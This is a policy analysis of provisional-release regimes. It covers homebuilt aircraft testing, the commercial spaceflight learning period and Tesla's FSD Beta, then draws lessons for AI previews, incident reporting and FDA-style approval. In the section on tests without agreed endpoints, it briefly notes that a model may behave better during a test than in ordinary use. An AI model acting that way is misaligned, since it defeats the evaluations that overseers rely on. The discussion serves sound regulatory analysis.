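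Before the first flight, an FAA inspector or a private representative appointed by the agency inspects the finished aircraft once and reviews the builder's records. The aircraft then enters Phase I, when it makes test flights in an assigned area. eCFR's *Flight test areas* requires this area to be over open water or sparsely populated land with light air traffic. Only people essential to the flight can be on board, which usually means the pilot alone.

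FAA guidance calls for at least 25 hours of Phase I flight testing for an aircraft with a certified engine and propeller combination, and 40 hours for most others. By the end, the builder must have shown that the aircraft is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every maneuver it will perform, and that it has no hazardous characteristics. The builder should also use the test data to write a flight manual. In Phase II, the aircraft can leave the test area and carry non-paying passengers.

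After a major change, an aircraft must return to Phase I for at least five hours. The FAA therefore treats a heavily modified aircraft as partly untested, even if the original flew well. Google, by contrast, decided for itself which tests to rerun when it updated the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview.

The weak point of Phase I is that the builder ends it by signing a statement in the aircraft's logbook, and the FAA does not have to see the test plan, the results or the manual. In a survey for the study, 16% of builders who had reached this stage described their test plan as "somewhat informal". In Britain, a test pilot from the aviation regulator had to agree to the test program beforehand and accept the results before the aircraft received its full permit. The NTSB recommended that the FAA review test plans and completed tests too.

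### The accident record

Homebuilt aircraft made up nearly 10% of the American general aviation fleet (mostly private and recreational aircraft) and flew about 4% of its hours. In 2011, they had about 15% of the fleet's accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents. From 2001 to 2010, their accident rate per hour flown was 2.5 to 3 times that of comparable factory-built aircraft, and their fatal accident rate was about four times as high.

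Of the homebuilts in accidents over that decade, 9% had flown for less than 10 hours, compared with 0.3% of the factory-built aircraft. This comparison exaggerates the difference in quality, because the two fleets have different operating histories and few factory-built aircraft in private use are that new. But early flights still appear dangerous. Of 224 homebuilt accidents in 2011, 34 happened during Phase I (the study's summary says 32), and eight of those were fatal.

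The pilot was alone in 32 of the 34 Phase I accidents. In one of the other two, both people on board died. Phase I cannot make a first flight safe, but its rule against passengers probably saved lives by limiting the number of people on board.

Phase I also tests the aircraft but doesn't prepare later owners to fly it. In 2011, 14 accidents occurred on a new owner's first flight in a used homebuilt, compared with 10 on the first flight of a newly built one. More than half of the aircraft in accidents that year had been bought used, although only 23.5% of the owners surveyed had bought theirs that way. Because nobody checked the test results, some builders never wrote a flight manual, and the buyer had to learn how the aircraft behaved by flying it.

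Two of the 34 Phase I aircraft had also changed owners before their tests were complete. The new owners described the accident flights as a way to get to know the aircraft, not as tests.

An older analysis, Kitplanes' *homebuilt aircraft safety 1998 2008*, estimated how much of the extra risk comes from the test period. Homebuilts had an annual accident rate per aircraft about 44% above that of the whole US fleet. Excluding those with fewer than 40 hours of flying time cut the difference to about 15%. The 15% figure makes homebuilts past the 40-hour mark look safer than they are, because the average homebuilt flies fewer hours. An Australian government study, ATSB's *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2*, covered 1988 to 2010 and found that mechanical failures were still significantly more common in amateur-built aircraft after the test phase.

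Fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft have fallen since 2012. AviationPros' *EAA Reports Major Improvement For Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety in 2013* gives 50 for fiscal year 2012 and 35 for 2013. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents builders and owners, reported 29 for the year to September 2025 (EAA (2026)). These are counts rather than rates, but the association says flying hours in experimental aircraft have increased. Kitplanes found that accidents per registered homebuilt fell by about 30% between 2000 and 2021, while the rate for the whole fleet stayed about the same.

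The association attributes the progress to education rather than regulation. That may be right, but the cause can't be determined from the totals alone. The totals also don't include an update to the NTSB's per-hour comparison with similar factory-built aircraft, so it is unclear how much of that gap remains.

### Spaceflight and the learning period

Owners of homebuilt aircraft cannot use them to run an airline, but a space company can sell seats on a vehicle that the government has not certified as safe for passengers. According to the FAA, the company must tell passengers this in writing, explain the hazards, let them ask questions and obtain their written consent before the flight. The agency checks that the vehicle works as intended, but it does this to protect people and property not involved in the flight.

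The FAA regulates some of what happens on board. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* lists requirements that include life support, smoke detection and fire suppression. The agency also sets crew training and health standards, because a crew that loses control of a spacecraft could endanger people below. Passengers benefit from these rules too, but the FAA cannot generally require a safer seat or an escape system just to protect them.

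In 2004, Congress set an eight-year "learning period" during which the FAA could not write general rules for the safety of people on board, to give a new industry time to develop without heavy regulation. The restriction does not cover design features and operating practices that have already caused a serious or fatal injury, or contributed to an event with a high risk of one. The FAA can therefore act after an accident or a near miss, but has much less power to act on an engineer's warning beforehand.

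The learning period now ends on January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). Congress has extended the original eight-year period at least six times, to a total of 23 years. It first extended the period to October 2015 and then to October 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Several shorter extensions followed, including one from May 2024 to January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), before Congress set the 2028 date.

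No commercial spaceflight has killed a tourist or a government astronaut. In 2014, a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed one crew member and injured another. The record is encouraging, but there have been too few flights to show that the risk is low. Even 100 consecutive flights without a death would be statistically consistent with a fatal accident rate of about 3% per flight, which would be intolerable for an airline.

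### People who consent and people on the ground

Both regimes let informed adults take risks that they could not impose on others. A pilot or space tourist chooses the flight and benefits from it. Someone living under the flight path does neither and may not know the flight is taking place. A warning cannot protect that person, so the government restricts the flight itself.

| | Homebuilt aircraft | Commercial spaceflight |
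|---|---|---|
| People on the ground | Tests over water or sparsely populated land; limits over cities afterwards | FAA license, with checks to protect the public |
| Passengers | None during testing, then a warning | Written notice and consent |
| Selling seats to the public | Barred for airline and charter flights | Allowed |
| Safety checks for those on board | One inspection, then the builder's own tests | A few basic requirements; most new rules blocked |
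| End of the special status | Usually none | Congress can let the restriction on rules expire |

The FAA keeps everyone who isn't needed off an experimental aircraft during Phase I flight tests, and asks passengers to accept the remaining risk only afterward. Until then, a friend of the builder can't come along just for the ride, even if they fully understand the danger. This is a better model than a warning alone because it exposes fewer people when the least is known about the aircraft.

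The distinction between consenting users and bystanders is harder to apply when both share the same space, as with Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta on public roads. It is harder still for an AI model, because its users can harm people anywhere and the developer can't confine a public test to an unpopulated area. The nearest equivalent is choosing who uses the model first, which only works if those users can't easily harm others.

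### How informed the consent is

The builder of a homebuilt aircraft knows it better than almost anyone. A passenger may know only that it has "experimental" painted by the door, and not how the builder tested it or how often such aircraft crash. Space tourists get a fuller explanation, but most of them cannot judge a rocket's engineering, and there have been too few flights for even an honest company to estimate the chance of death precisely.

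Consent still has value. People climb dangerous mountains without knowing the exact odds, and a ban on every poorly understood risk would have prevented much of early aviation. But consent is a weak reason to leave out a precaution that would impose little burden and that passengers would want if they understood it. The NTSB's proposed fuel-system test, for example, would not stop anyone from building an aircraft, but it could catch leaks and faulty installation before the first flight.

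### Whether the learning period should end

Some in the industry want to keep the current arrangement. The Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* proposes extending the learning period by at least eight years and keeping the consent rules indefinitely. In April 2025, an industry advisory committee convened by the FAA found no "urgent need for a new safety framework" because the business was still at an early stage. It also doubted that the FAA had enough staff and money for the work.

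On the other side, the FAA, the industry's regulator, told Congress in 2023 that it and the industry were ready to move to a new framework. An independent review that year by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, also recommended letting the learning period expire.

Congress had expected companies to use the time to agree on voluntary safety standards, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that work on standards for human safety had been slow. The industry committee replied that the pace matched the small number of flights and the amount companies still had to learn. This argument has some merit, since a rule based on a handful of flights could lock in a poor design. But it could also justify extensions for as long as the industry stays small, and companies have little reason to hurry if Congress keeps postponing the deadline.

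A clear test of readiness would help Congress decide when the industry has learned enough. The FAA has proposed indicators, but it admits that they have no specific, measurable thresholds, so Congress can't use them to settle the question. The agency also no longer has a formal body for industry advice. It closed one committee in 2025, and the other finished its work that year.

Ending the learning period would not protect passengers immediately either. In 2024 the FAA estimated that, without another extension, final rules would take effect around April 2028, more than three years after the January 2025 deadline. If Congress lets the period lapse in 2028 and the work takes as long, passengers will probably fly without those rules until at least 2031. A fatal accident could speed up the rulemaking, but the FAA might then have to write the rules in a hurry.

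## Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta

In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of selected customers Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), software that steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets as well as highways. Drivers had to supervise it constantly and take over when it made a mistake. About two years later, Tesla opened the beta to every customer in North America who had bought the feature, which by then cost $15,000. These customers tested the software among pedestrians and other drivers who had not agreed to take part.

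The car industry ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Tesla classifies FSD as Level 2, which means the system can steer and control speed at the same time but the driver must stay fully engaged. Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, is also Level 2.

### Sale without prior approval

No regulator approved FSD Beta before Tesla released it, so Tesla decided for itself how much evidence of safety was enough. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and those standards don't include a driving test for this kind of software. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly acts after release, by investigating possible defects and seeking recalls.

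Self-certification also applies to cars that nobody can take over. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, after self-certifying the car. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind that certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

European regulators have to approve such systems first, but the public may not see the evidence there either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is sealed.

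### From selected drivers to every buyer

In autumn 2021, Tesla let more owners request the beta if they agreed to have the car score their driving. This "Safety Score" ranged from 0 to 100 and used measures such as hard braking, sharp turns and following distance. Tesla first admitted people with perfect scores, then gradually lowered the minimum score, and in November 2022 it dropped the requirement for North American buyers.

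Starting with careful drivers was sensible, but Tesla's Safety Score mostly measured how well people drove without the software. Supervising the software is a different skill, because the main danger is that a driver stops paying attention after many uneventful miles. The score also didn't measure how safe the software was, and Tesla did not publish a safety target that the software had to meet before more people got it.

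In spring 2024, Tesla replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the product's name. The new word is more useful because it describes what the driver must do. But the driver's duties stayed the same, and no regulator had certified that testing was complete. Tesla ended the provisional status by renaming the product, much as Google did when it turned Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental into a preview.

### The crash-reporting order

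In June 2021, NHTSA ordered carmakers and technology companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems. It has amended the order three times, most recently in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order explicitly covers prototype software, so a company can't avoid reporting by calling its product a beta.

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This window covers cases where the driver or the software switched the system off just before impact. The rules for serious crashes involving Level 2 systems have loosened, as the current order, NHTSA's 2022 data summary and Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* show.

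| | Original order, June 2021 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after the company learns of the crash | One day | Five days |
| Updates | On the tenth day | Monthly, if there is important new information |
| Crashes covered | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except that a tow-away alone no longer counts |

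Companies testing driverless cars must still report tow-aways, as well as many crashes that only damage property. The order applies these stricter rules to prototypes of any system meant to become driverless. Tesla promoted FSD as a step towards a self-driving car, so there was a reasonable case for applying them to FSD, but NHTSA has treated it as Level 2.

A company that reports late or untruthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In August 2025, the agency began an audit of Tesla because it had submitted multiple reports "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal (2025).

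Even prompt crash reports can't show how safe a system is, because companies do not have to report how many cars they have or how far those cars travel. If one company reports 100 crashes over a billion miles and another reports 20 over 100 million, the second has fewer crashes but twice the crash rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the data are also uneven, since some carmakers learn of crashes automatically while others wait for a customer to complain. Tesla's cars send back a lot of data, so a simple count probably makes Tesla look worse than some of its rivals.

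Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of each report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Without these, an outsider may know that someone died but not which system was on or what it did.

### The February 2023 recall

On January 25, 2023, NHTSA asked Tesla to recall FSD Beta because of how it behaved in four situations, which Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes. The car could enter some intersections when the light had been yellow for a while, stop for the wrong length of time at a stop sign, fail to adjust its speed properly when the limit changed, or go straight from a turn-only lane.

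NHTSA found in its own tests that the feature created "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" (Michigan Public, 2023). Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled 362,758 cars. It knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related, and of no injuries or deaths.

Tesla fixed the cars with a software update sent over the internet, which spared owners the garage visit that an ordinary recall requires. But Tesla's *Important Safety Recall*, the letter to owners, said only that the update would "improve" how the car handled these maneuvers. Owners could check that the new version was installed but could not tell how often it still made the same mistakes.

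In October 2025, NHTSA opened a wider investigation into traffic violations, covering about 2.9 million cars with either the "Beta" or the "Supervised" version. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars drove through red lights, in some cases after coming to a complete stop. Others moved into oncoming lanes.

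Some cars had also driven straight on from turn-only lanes, one of the faults the 2023 recall was meant to fix. This suggests that a recall of one version gives limited assurance about later ones. It does not prove that the original fix failed, because Tesla had changed the software many times by then.

### The December 2023 recall

The second recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads, and concerned drivers' attention rather than the car's maneuvers. It followed an investigation that NHTSA opened in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) acknowledged that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", though the company again disagreed with the agency's analysis.

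The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer off the highway, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars had received it, almost 99% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (April 2024), which reported its findings on the old software, linked 467 crashes to three patterns, such as hitting an obstacle that an attentive driver would have seen. Thirteen of the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. The agency blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

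NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates when the hazard became visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. Many of the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were paying attention, so the monitoring was too easy to satisfy.

These findings are mostly about Autopilot. NHTSA categorized 75 FSD Beta crashes, one of them fatal, separately from the 467, so the largest public analysis of Tesla's driver assistance provides little information about the beta.

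On the day it closed that investigation, the agency opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that drivers had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. Drivers inclined to misuse the system are probably the least likely to choose stricter controls, so the 99% figure overstates how many drivers the recall protected.

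### Poor visibility and recent deaths

FSD relies entirely on cameras, which work badly in glare, fog and dust. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and added software that was supposed to detect when the cameras could not see well enough and alert the driver. In October 2024, after crashes involving FSD, NHTSA began investigating whether this software worked. One of the crashes had killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

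By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes and upgraded its investigation, which now covers 3.2 million cars (KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). In the crashes it reviewed, the system either missed the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that an update it had since developed might have affected only three of the nine.

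NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) dates the fatal crash to November 28, 2023, and Tesla's report of it to June 27, 2024. Tesla began work on the update the next day. The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the seven-month gap does not by itself prove that Tesla broke the rule. But cars with the same weakness stayed on the road during that time, and the agency believes limits in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes.

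More deaths followed in 2026. In September, Popa described two fatal crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a man had died after a Tesla crossed into oncoming traffic. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further crashes found in federal records. Tesla had withheld details of the first three crashes, and redactions also limit what the public can learn about the latest three.

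A report that a system was on does not show that it caused the crash. In Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without an investigation like the NTSB's, or at least an unredacted description of the crash, readers of the federal data can't tell a case like this from a software failure.

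### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says its customers are far safer with these features. For the last quarter of 2022, it reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.4 million miles without it, as quoted in EV inFocus' *Tesla to recall 2mn vehicles*. On these figures, driving with Autopilot looks about 3.5 times as safe.

The main problem is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose a feature has no effect on safety, and cars crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere. If 95% of miles driven with the feature are on highways, compared with 40% of miles driven without it, drivers will crash about once every 4.2 million miles with the feature and once every 1.5 million miles without it. The feature would appear to make driving nearly three times as safe.

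Tesla's crash counts are also incomplete. NHTSA found that the company mostly received data on crashes in which an air bag or similar device went off, and air bags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Even then, a damaged antenna or a lack of phone signal could prevent the data from reaching Tesla. These gaps may affect both of Tesla's figures equally, but they make comparisons with national police statistics misleading for either figure.

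The 2022 comparison also covers Autopilot rather than FSD. A similar figure for FSD would reduce the highway problem, because people also use FSD in cities. But it would still measure the software and an alert driver together, and drivers may switch FSD off when the road gets difficult. A fair comparison would need similar roads, weather, cars and drivers.

NHTSA did not have the basic mileage data for the visibility investigation either. In July 2026, almost six years after the beta began, it asked Tesla for monthly miles driven with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A regulator that lets a company test a product on the public should ask for this data at the start.

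### California's case over the names

In July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of deceptive marketing. It argued that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" suggested that the cars could drive themselves. Tesla replied that it had always told customers to supervise the cars.

In December 2025, an administrative judge sided with the California Department of Motor Vehicles and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department accepted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing first. In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it did not impose the suspension. Tesla could keep the name "Full Self-Driving" with "(Supervised)" after it.

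This was a modest result for three and a half years of work. Tesla had dropped the "Beta" label long before the case ended, and millions of cars already had the software. But the threat to its sales in a large market led Tesla to rename its product, which NHTSA's criticism of the name "Autopilot" had not done. NHTSA had pointed out that other carmakers generally use words such as "assist" or "team", which make it clearer that the driver still has a role.

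### What the beta label did

"Beta" gave drivers some warning that the software was unfinished, and Tesla required them to accept their duty to supervise before they first used it. But "Full Self-Driving" implied the opposite, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed that the cars did not need human intervention. Drivers also can't learn from a general warning when the software is about to fail. In the nine visibility crashes, NHTSA thought the drivers might not have known that the system was impaired or that they needed to act, so a timely alert would have helped them much more than the word "Beta".

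The beta label did little to shift legal responsibility, because drivers were already responsible for supervising any Level 2 system. They still are now that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving "Supervised", and prosecutors can charge them after a crash. The driver in the Texas case faces a manslaughter charge, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*.

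Tesla was also held responsible. NHTSA pressed it to recall the beta in February 2023, and the December recall was based on the principle that a carmaker has to plan for foreseeable driver inattention. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash, although the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. The beta label's main effect was probably commercial, since it let Tesla sell unfinished software while presenting the software's mistakes as a normal part of testing.

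## What the cases share and where AI differs

The table compares the nine cases. The row on AI laws covers the EU, California and New York, and the emergency row includes the antibody tests that the FDA let companies sell without review.

| Case | Evidence before use | Who judged it | What the label said | Limits on use | Monitoring | Exit rule | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Google's unpublished tests | Google | "Experimental" | None after four days | No specific duty | None; Google renamed it | First safety report came 22 days after release |
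| Claude Mythos Preview | Detailed tests, some by outsiders | Anthropic | "Gated research preview" | Chosen partners, cybersecurity only | Anthropic's automated detectors | No date set | Outsiders reportedly got in on the first day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests and a government review | OpenAI and US officials | "Limited preview" | About 20 customers | None required by the order | No deadline | Secret criteria |
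| AI laws | Risk assessment or public report | Mostly the developer | No legal effect | Few | Incident reports; more under the EU Code | No provisional status | Untested on previews |
| Accelerated drug approval | Trials showing an effect on a surrogate | FDA | Benefit still uncertain | Serious conditions | Confirmatory trial, regular progress reports | Full approval or withdrawal | Late trials, slow withdrawals |
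| COVID-19 emergency authorization | "May be effective"; no review of early antibody tests | FDA, or the seller for those tests | Emergency use only, or not reviewed | Varied by product | Required, except for unreviewed tests | Revocation or end of the emergency | Bad antibody tests on sale |
| Homebuilt aircraft | One inspection, then test flights | FAA, then the builder | "Experimental" | No passengers during tests, no airline flights | Accident investigations | Usually none | Nobody checks the test results |
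| Commercial spaceflight | Checks to protect the public | FAA for the public, the company for passengers | Not certified as safe | Written consent | FAA can act after an accident or near miss | Congress can let the ban on rules expire | Repeated extensions |
| Tesla FSD Beta | Tesla's own tests | Tesla | "Beta" | Selected drivers, later any buyer | Crash reports without mileage | None; Tesla renamed it | Regulator lacked basic data |

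The FDA is the only regulator in the table that weighed a product's benefits to its users before release, and it skipped that step for early antibody tests. In most of the other cases, the developer decided whether its own evidence was good enough.

### Labels and limits on use

A preview label does little to protect people unless it comes with limits on use. Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, the antibody tests and the later Tesla beta all carried some kind of warning, but they were available to the general public or any willing buyer. A homebuilt aircraft labeled "experimental" also has an assigned test area and a ban on passengers, and those limits would work about as well without the label. Claude Mythos Preview fits the same pattern, since the partner list, rather than the word "preview", kept the number of users down.

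Spaceflight is harder to classify. Passengers get a warning and few protections, but there have been too few flights to tell whether the warning makes any difference, and the price of a seat has probably limited exposure more than any rule has.

A label can still reduce what a developer owes. Google used one to postpone a safety report and to cap its liability to customers.

### Late evidence

Evidence that might count against a product tends to arrive late once a company is selling it. Accelerated approval is the best-documented example, but the problem also affects drugs with ordinary approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies and had submitted another eight for review. The other 51 (60%) were neither finished nor under review. Tesla's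 regulator did not ask for basic mileage data until almost six years after the beta began.

COVID-19 vaccines and hydroxychloroquine are exceptions to the pattern. Pfizer's main trial was well advanced when the FDA authorized its vaccine, and full approval followed eight months later. For hydroxychloroquine, British researchers who had no product to sell were already running the decisive trial. Evidence seems to arrive on time when the study is under way before sales begin, or when someone other than the seller runs it.

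Carpenter and Ezell also explain why drug companies usually cooperate before approval. Their newest products earn the most, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next drug. AI developers depend on their next model at least as much. A regulator that could delay that model would have strong leverage to demand overdue evidence about the last one, but the EU, California and New York laws do not make a new release conditional on meeting outstanding obligations for an earlier one.

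### Duties that nobody tracks

The antibody tests, homebuilt aircraft and Google's voluntary commitments all involved duties that no official checked. Some aircraft builders never wrote the flight manual they were supposed to, and nobody had the job of telling Google that its safety report was due. The EPA's pesticide registrations, which are not in the table, are the clearest example, because the agency could not say which companies had submitted their data.

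Tracking alone is not enough, however. The FDA publishes the status of each confirmatory trial, but 24 requirements were still overdue in January 2026. A public database can reveal a delay, but it doesn't solve practical problems such as recruiting patients.

Anthropic is a partial exception in the other direction. It promised to report on Project Glasswing within 90 days and did so in about half that time, although no regulator enforced the promise. It had announced the deadline publicly, so any journalist could check whether it was met. It also published the ledger that VulnCheck later used to criticize the program. A developer that publishes dates and records lets outsiders do some of the tracking, but only of the duties it chooses to disclose.

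### Withdrawal and expiry

Neither Makena's approval nor the FDA's tolerance of unreviewed COVID-19 tests had an end date. Makena took 30 months to remove, and the FDA was still tolerating the tests in late 2021. Hydroxychloroquine's authorization had no expiry date either, but it ended after 79 days. AI models have also been withdrawn quickly. Fable 5 went offline within hours, and Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 11 days' notice.

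Withdrawing a product is therefore hard mainly when the seller or its customers want to keep it and the regulator has to prove its case. If approval expires automatically, the burden of proof moves to the seller, as it does with the EU's yearly renewals for drugs.

An expiry date works only if it is hard to extend, unlike the one for the restriction on spaceflight rules. An indefinite status can be tolerable if its limits are permanent, as they are for homebuilt aircraft.

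### What a developer can correct after release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or remove it for everyone within hours. To recall a product, drug companies and test manufacturers have to find it in pharmacies and laboratories. Tesla can update its cars remotely, but the December 2023 update still had not reached about 1% of them two years later. The speed with which a company can fix or withdraw a hosted model is a good reason to ask for less evidence before releasing it than before releasing a product that is hard to recall, at least where the likely harm is small or reversible.

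The developer can also record how people use a hosted model, which makes some faults much quicker to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 requests. The developer needs about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Twenty customers who each send 1,000 requests a day would take 15 days to send that many, slightly longer than the GPT-5.6 Sol preview lasted. A free app with 100 million requests a day would reach that number in less than five minutes.

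But the developer still has to recognize the dangerous answer, and its logs cover only the conversation, so they may show that somebody obtained code for an attack but not whether the attack took place. The developer also controls the logs and may have reasons not to disclose them.

Drug regulators deal with a similar conflict of interest by running their own databases of suspected side effects. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends this approach for AI because it works even when the company deploying a system is causing the problem. It also argues that regulators should examine a system as people use it, which may differ from the version the company tested before release.

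Incident reports can also improve later tests. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of reports in an FDA database that medical devices were failing patients of particular races, which led to new guidance on who should take part in trials. Such reports could be especially useful for AI, because a developer may be testing the next model within weeks.

### Harm that a recall cannot undo

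None of this helps once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download. All three AI releases in the table were hosted models, so they provide no evidence about how to supervise a model that its developer can't take back. Carpenter and Ezell point out that even unreleased weights carry a risk because a thief could copy and use them, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. They ask whether a regulator would need to approve some development work as well as the release.

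Switching off a hosted model also can't undo what people have already done with it. Someone who has used it to find a flaw in a hospital's software still knows about the flaw.

Unlike people who take a provisional drug, the hospital's patients never agreed to the risk, and a bank's customers may not even know that an AI system assessed them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) distinguishes a system's "users", often companies, from its "subjects", the people they use it on, who usually have less power. A label aimed at users does not help subjects such as these patients and customers.

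### Tests without an agreed endpoint

The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, so it can check whether patients with those conditions do better. A general-purpose model has no single use to test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the uses of such a model share no objective, which leaves regulators to rely on technical features, such as computing power, that are weak indicators of any particular danger. The EU, California and New York all base their thresholds on such features.

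Current safety tests resemble surrogate endpoints. A high score for reproducing known software flaws suggests that a model would help an attacker, but does not prove it. For a drug, a confirmatory trial can later check whether an improvement in the surrogate goes along with longer survival. But for a general-purpose model, regulators and developers have not agreed on which final outcome to check or how much harm would be acceptable.

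Carpenter and Ezell think the difficulty of identifying and estimating risks is one of the two greatest obstacles to drug-style approval for AI, along with enforcement. Researchers know many of the ways a drug can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each will happen. With advanced AI, they may be unable to assign probabilities to the dangers they can list, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI red teaming can likewise miss dangers that testers don't include. A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

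Testing is still useful because developers can measure some abilities that could cause severe harm, including hacking, well enough to compare models. And having an obvious outcome to measure, such as crashes per mile for Tesla's software, doesn't guarantee good evidence.

AI Now adds that regulators should ask about benefits as well as harms. The FDA can accept serious side effects from a drug that extends lives because it has evidence of both. AI developers publish many benchmark scores, but these don't show how much a model improves anyone's work or health, so a regulator can't judge whether its risks are worth taking.

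### Studies that outlast the model

In the Medicare study, the median confirmatory trial for cancer drugs lasted 17 months. Google Cloud's previews last about six months on average, and Microsoft normally retires a finished model after 18 months. A 17-month study that began on the day of release would end about 11 months after the average Google preview and about a month before Microsoft retired a finished model.

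*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on healthcare AI often compared AI to drugs. The paper treats the comparison as a rough guide, since a drug's chemistry is stable while an AI system changes over time and depends on its setting. It also argues that researchers can run good trials of opaque AI systems, because they can show that a treatment works without knowing how.

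In the EU and UK, a company can make minor changes to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but needs approval before making a change that could affect safety or quality (*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025)). It is harder to tell which changes to an AI model are minor, because a little extra training can alter the model's behavior unexpectedly.

Comparing each version with the last one can also miss small changes that add up. The FDA clears many medical devices because they resemble an earlier device. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) reports that reviews have found "predicate creep", in which slight differences between generations accumulate until the newest device is far from the original. Google partly relied on its March tests for the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a practice that would carry the same risk if it became a habit.

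Continuous trials may suit AI better than trials of one frozen model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let developers update a medical AI system during a trial, under the trial's rules and with constant monitoring. For features that influence what users do, the paper suggests a limited release with criteria for stopping set in advance. This would give faster answers but could still miss harms that take years to appear.

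### Where an approval gate would go

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, makes the more ambitious case for copying the FDA. After interviewing 20 experts and comparing general-purpose models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category, it concluded that the models are at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It therefore recommends requiring regulatory approval for the most capable models before they reach the market, and a second approval for some high-risk applications. Because there is no consensus yet on what safe development looks like, the institute would start with light approval requirements and strong transparency rules, then set firmer thresholds as regulators learned more.

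AI Now, an American research group, is more cautious and calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor". It thinks FDA-style approval best suits applications, such as a system for screening job candidates, where a regulator can test a specific claim. Listing every possible harm from the underlying model in advance may be impossible, and the rules that banks follow to limit systemic risk may be a better guide there. At a minimum, AI Now wants developers to document their models well enough for others to evaluate applications built on them.

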